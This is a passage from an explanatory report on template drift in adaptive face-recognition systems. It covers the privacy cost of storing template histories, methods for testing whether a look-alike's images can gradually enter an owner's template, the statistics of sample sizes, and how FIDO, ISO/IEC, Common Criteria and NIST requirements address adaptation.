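Restoring a clean template doesn't undo what an intruder has already done, so the operator should review every access since the first doubtful update. If the system has kept the embeddings of successful attempts, it can compare them with the trusted template. For example, an attempt that was 0.85 from the contaminated average may be 1.20 from the trusted one, too far to be accepted. The operator can then check that session for actions such as a payment, a new fingerprint or a changed PIN. Some of the attempts flagged this way will be genuine ones by Anna, for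 example when she was wearing sunglasses. The comparison will also miss any attempt by Clara that was close enough to the trusted template to pass.

### The privacy cost of keeping a history

Saving a copy of the average every day takes less than 50 kilobytes a year, so storage is hardly an obstacle. But each copy is more data for someone to steal, and people cannot change their faces as they would a password.

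Systems usually store templates instead of photographs to protect privacy. *Reversing the Irreversible* (2024), a survey of ways to recover the original biometric sample from a stolen template, calls such recovery a serious risk. Template protection schemes, which store a disguised form of the template, may not remove this risk. Russu warns that an attacker may be able to reconstruct a template from the system's accept or refuse decisions alone, and *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (2026) studies how much of this feedback is needed to defeat such schemes.

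A dated history can also reveal more than a single template does. It may show when Anna started wearing glasses, and the times of her updates show when she used the phone. If Clara's face has entered the template, the history also contains her biometric data, although she never enrolled.

Short retention reduces these risks but limits what the system can undo. If it deletes everything after 30 days, it cannot reverse an attack that took two months. One compromise is to keep the original enrolment permanently, along with one copy each from the previous day, week and month. The system can store these as averages in protected hardware and delete them when the owner resets face recognition. The log for reviewing accesses needs a separate embedding for each successful attempt, which makes it harder to shrink, so it should have the shortest retention period.

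If the face recognition network changes, the stored embeddings can no longer be compared with new ones, so the system should delete them and start again with a supervised enrolment. Keeping the original photographs would avoid this, but photographs are more sensitive than embeddings.

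## Testing a system for drift

Update limits, detectors and rollbacks protect Anna only if her phone has them and they work. To find out, an evaluator enrols someone on a test device, presents known sequences of images and measures what changes.

### Finding out what adapts

The evaluator first needs to know what triggers a template update: an ordinary match, a PIN entered after a near miss, or a menu option. The evaluator also needs to ask the supplier how the system compares images, how many samples it keeps and for how long, and whether its threshold is fixed or calculated.

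Some suppliers have already had to provide part of what a drift test needs. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the test rules for the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies sign-in technology. It requires vendors to tell the laboratory whether their product adapts, and to provide a test version that can clear an enrolment, compare stored images and log every interaction. A drift test also needs functions to show similarity scores, save and restore templates, and switch updates off.

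Without the supplier's help, an evaluator can test people at the camera but sees only whether each one is accepted or refused. The evaluator therefore cannot tell a lower threshold from an acceptance region that has widened in every direction.

### Recording the starting point

Before the first update, the evaluator saves the template, both thresholds and the software version. The evaluator also sets aside pictures of Anna, several look-alikes and many strangers as probes, which are used only for measurement and never enter the template. Some probes should score just above or below the threshold, because their results will change first.

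Giot and colleagues used the same typing samples to update the template and to measure error rates. This requires less data, but each session is then measured on different samples, so a change in the error rate may come from the samples rather than the template. They also reported equal error rates, which cannot show whether acceptance has widened at a fixed threshold. A drift test should therefore use the product's own threshold.

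Running one sequence twice from the same saved template is also useful. If the results differ, the software has some randomness, and the evaluator has to repeat each sequence often enough to tell drift from chance.

Research datasets are convenient for large tests, but the network may have trained on images of the same people. When Wu and colleagues removed the people that a training collection shared with common test sets, average accuracy on five test sets fell by 0.03 to 0.13 percentage points. A difference of 0.1 percentage points is small when ranking networks, but it is ten times the false match rate that NIST allows. Wu and colleagues also limited how often one picture could appear in their new test sets, so that a single odd image could not dominate the results.

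### Running the sequences

Each sequence starts from the same saved template:

| Images presented | What should happen | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicates of Anna | Little change | Her other pictures fail, or other people's scores rise |
| Varied pictures of Anna | The system refuses her less often | No improvement, which removes the reason for updating |
| Look-alikes such as Clara | Few updates and no lasting rise in their scores | Each accepted picture makes the next acceptance more likely |
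| Unrelated people | Almost no updates | Their pictures keep entering the template |

Anna's varied pictures should stay in the order she took them, since the system is supposed to follow changes over time. The evaluator should present Clara's pictures once consecutively and once mixed with Anna's, because the order affects how far a fixed window shifts. If entering a PIN after a near miss can trigger an update, the evaluator should test that separately.

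The evaluator should test both a new template and a well-used one, because a growing window is easiest to shift just after enrolment. A test that begins after a hundred harmless updates will make the system look safer than it is for a new owner.

It is best to decide the number of updates in advance. With a fixed window, the sequence should be long enough to replace every enrolled image. If the supplier says that added images expire, or that the template can move only a certain distance, the sequence should continue past that limit to check the claim.

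Siblings and twins can take part if they consent, preferably on the laboratory's devices so that no participant's own phone stores a relative's face. Wu and colleagues also mention existing datasets of twins and look-alikes. These allow thousands of runs, but they cannot test the camera, the check for fake faces or the PIN route.

### Measuring without adding more images

After every update, the evaluator copies the template, turns off updates on the copy and scores all the probes against it. The log should include refused images as well as accepted ones. Otherwise, a system that accepts all four of Clara's pictures looks the same as one that accepts four of 400.

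On an ordinary phone, every measurement is an unlock attempt and may itself update the template. If Clara tries ten times after each step to measure her accept rate, those attempts may change the template more than the planned sequence does. One way to avoid this is to enrol Anna afresh for each sequence length, say 0, 5, 10 and 20 attempts, and measure only at the end of each sequence. This takes more work, and each length needs several enrolments because some may happen to be worse than others.

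The evaluator then repeats the whole test with updates switched off. With stored images, the scores should stay exactly the same. If they don't, something other than the template has changed, perhaps the software version. With live participants, this control shows how much people improve through practice. Clara, for example, may have learned to hold the phone at an angle that works.

If the phone has no such switch, the nearest substitute is to enrol Anna again before each of Clara's attempts. Clara can still practise, but she cannot benefit from pictures the phone stored earlier.

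### Telling the findings apart

The readings separate the possible explanations if the evaluator looks at them together:

| Finding | Stored threshold | Clara's scores | Strangers | Anna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Changed | Unchanged | More accepted | Refused less often |
| Template moved towards Clara | Unchanged | Higher | About as before | Some pictures newly refused |
| Region extended to Clara | Unchanged | Higher | About as before | Still accepted |
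| Wider acceptance in general | Unchanged | Usually higher | More accepted | Depends on the comparison rule |
| Plain resemblance | Unchanged | High from the start, even without updates | As before | As before |

A system may show two of these at once, for example if it recalculates its threshold from a contaminated template. Testing the saved templates at the original threshold then shows how much of the change came from the template alone.

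The average FAR is the measurement most likely to mislead, because it can hide drift in a single template. Suppose 245 people enrol and the evaluator compares each template with one picture of each of the other 244, for 59,780 comparisons. If Anna's template has drifted and now accepts Clara, that adds one false accept, which raises the average FAR by only 0.0017 percentage points. NIST allows a FAR of 0.01%, so the system could still pass.

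If Clara is not among the 245, the average may not change. The measured FAR might stay the same even if every one of the 245 templates had drifted towards a sibling outside the test group. The FIDO Alliance advises laboratories to leave identical twins out of the test group, and its age rules exclude everyone under 18. These exclusions make sense for estimating how often adult strangers match, but they remove the people who matter most in a drift test.

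The report should give each look-alike's accept rate before and after the updates, with and without the control, and state the worst case as well as the average.

### How many people and images a test needs

Suppose the true false accept rate is p. The chance of seeing no false accepts in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pN is about 3. A test with no false accepts therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a rate below about

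3/N

A laboratory can get many comparisons from a moderate number of people by comparing everyone with everyone else, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

| Claimed FAR | Trials without a false accept | People needed if each pair counts as one trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 245 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 775 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 2,450 |

The FIDO Alliance accepts 80% confidence, for which 1.61/N replaces 3/N. With 245 people and no false accepts, this supports a rate below 0.0054%.

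A system can also pass with some errors. In a FIDO simulation with 298,900 comparisons, 23 false accepts met the limit of one in 10,000 at 80% confidence, and 17 met it at 95%. The simulation spread these errors at random, whereas real ones tend to cluster around a few people whose faces are easy to confuse.

The same clustering is why repeated images of one person don't count as separate trials. If 300 strangers each try 100 times and nobody gets in, that looks like 30,000 trials. But a stranger whose first picture scores far below the threshold will probably fail with the other 99 too. Survey statisticians estimate the effective number of trials by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per person and ρ is the correlation between them. As a rough guide:

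| Correlation between one person's attempts | Effective trials | FAR supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 2,752 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 594 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 300 | 1% |

Even a weak correlation between pictures of the same stranger makes the test less than a tenth as informative as it looks. Adding more strangers would help far more than adding pictures of the same ones.

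The FIDO Alliance handles clustering with a method called bootstrapping. At least 1,000 times, the laboratory draws people at random from the test group, allowing repeats, then draws from each person's attempts and calculates the FAR. Someone who causes many false accepts will appear several times in some draws and not at all in others, so the rates spread out and the upper limit rises. The method doesn't work when there are no false accepts, because every draw then gives a rate of zero. In that case the laboratory uses the 1.61/N rule, although the N pairs share people and so are not fully independent.

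In a drift test, the images in a sequence depend on each other, because each accepted image changes the template used for the next. Each whole sequence therefore counts as one trial, and each trial needs a new pair of owner and look-alike. If none of 30 pairs ends with the look-alike accepted, the true acceptance rate could still be about 10%. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes 300 pairs with the same result. A claim of below 0.1% takes about 3,000, which is realistic only with a dataset.

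A much smaller test can still uncover a common problem. If one look-alike in five can get in through drift, a test of 14 pairs has a 96% chance of including at least one that does. The control also makes small tests more useful. For example, in a test of 30 look-alikes, six might get in only when updates are on and none only when they are off. If updates made no difference, the chance that all six would get in only with updates on would be 1 in 64.

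### What standards and certificates cover

None of the following texts sets out a test in which someone else's images enter the template and the evaluator measures the result.

ISO/IEC 19795-1, the general standard for biometric performance tests, states that for adaptive systems "some interim use" between enrolment and the tests of genuine users may be appropriate. The tester should fix the amount in advance and report it. This lets the template settle before the measurement, but the passage, which the FIDO Alliance reproduces, does not include an instruction to compare the template before and after this use.

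The FIDO rules are stricter about the order. The vendor states how many correct matches the system needs for training, and the laboratory switches adaptation off after that. The certificate therefore applies to a template that has learned only from its owner and can no longer change, whereas customers use the product with adaptation on.

The certification level also matters, but the FIDO document is inconsistent about which levels require a laboratory-tested FAR of one in 10,000. Its summary table lists levels 1+ and 2+, while a later passage lists levels 2 and 2+. The table is more plausible, because level 2 testing needs only 25 people. They form 300 pairs, and even with no false matches, that many pairs can only support a FAR below about 0.5% at 80% confidence. At levels 1 and 2, the one-in-10,000 figure probably rests on the vendor's own test data.

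For fake faces, the FIDO rules and NIST both refer to ISO/IEC 30107-3. The main measure is the share of presentations of each type of fake that the system accepts. FIDO laboratories make 14 types of fake for each of 15 enrolled people and present each one ten times. The test measures how often the system accepts a copy of Anna's face, but not how an accepted copy would change her template.

Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, has a module for unlocking devices with biometrics. The January 2026 draft, Biometrics Security iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Biometric enrolment and verification* (2026), requires a false match or false accept rate of at most one in 10,000, with at least 80% confidence. It describes two kinds of attacker, one who tries their own face and one who makes a fake by following public instructions. Neither description includes someone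 who gradually changes the template.

The draft also requires the user to re-enter the password for any change to the biometric authentication factor, which it uses to mean the template. Read literally, this would forbid an automatic update after an ordinary face match. But its examples are adding and revoking templates, and its requirements for enrolment and verification don't mention automatic updates. An evaluator should ask the certifying body which reading it applied. ICCC's *Biometric Security iTC Status Update* (2026), a conference listing from September, refers to the publication of version 2.1, so the final text may differ from the draft.

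NIST's guidelines require tests that follow ISO/IEC 19795-1. A Common Criteria certificate may not be enough to show that a system meets this requirement. In comments on an earlier NIST draft, the Biometrics Security iTC (2023) wrote that, to keep costs down, its own test guidance did not require full compliance with the standard.

NIST requires "a limit on the allowable time for adaptation" but doesn't say how long. The limit could apply to how long a template may keep changing, or to how long the system may hold a sample while it works out the update. Only the first would limit drift. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reports that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against the guidelines, has published criteria for the new version. A service seeking certification can therefore ask its assessor which meaning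 applies.

NIST also requires systems to erase the samples, and other biometric data derived from them, immediately after adaptation. This protects privacy, but it seems to rule out keeping a log of past embeddings for investigating an intrusion. Because the data is erased, an evaluator usually cannot reconstruct drift from a system already in service and has to record it on a test system.

Google sets its own biometric requirements for Android phones. An evaluator should check whether the edition for the phone's Android version has rules on template updates, because a strong rating for unlocking may not cover template updates.
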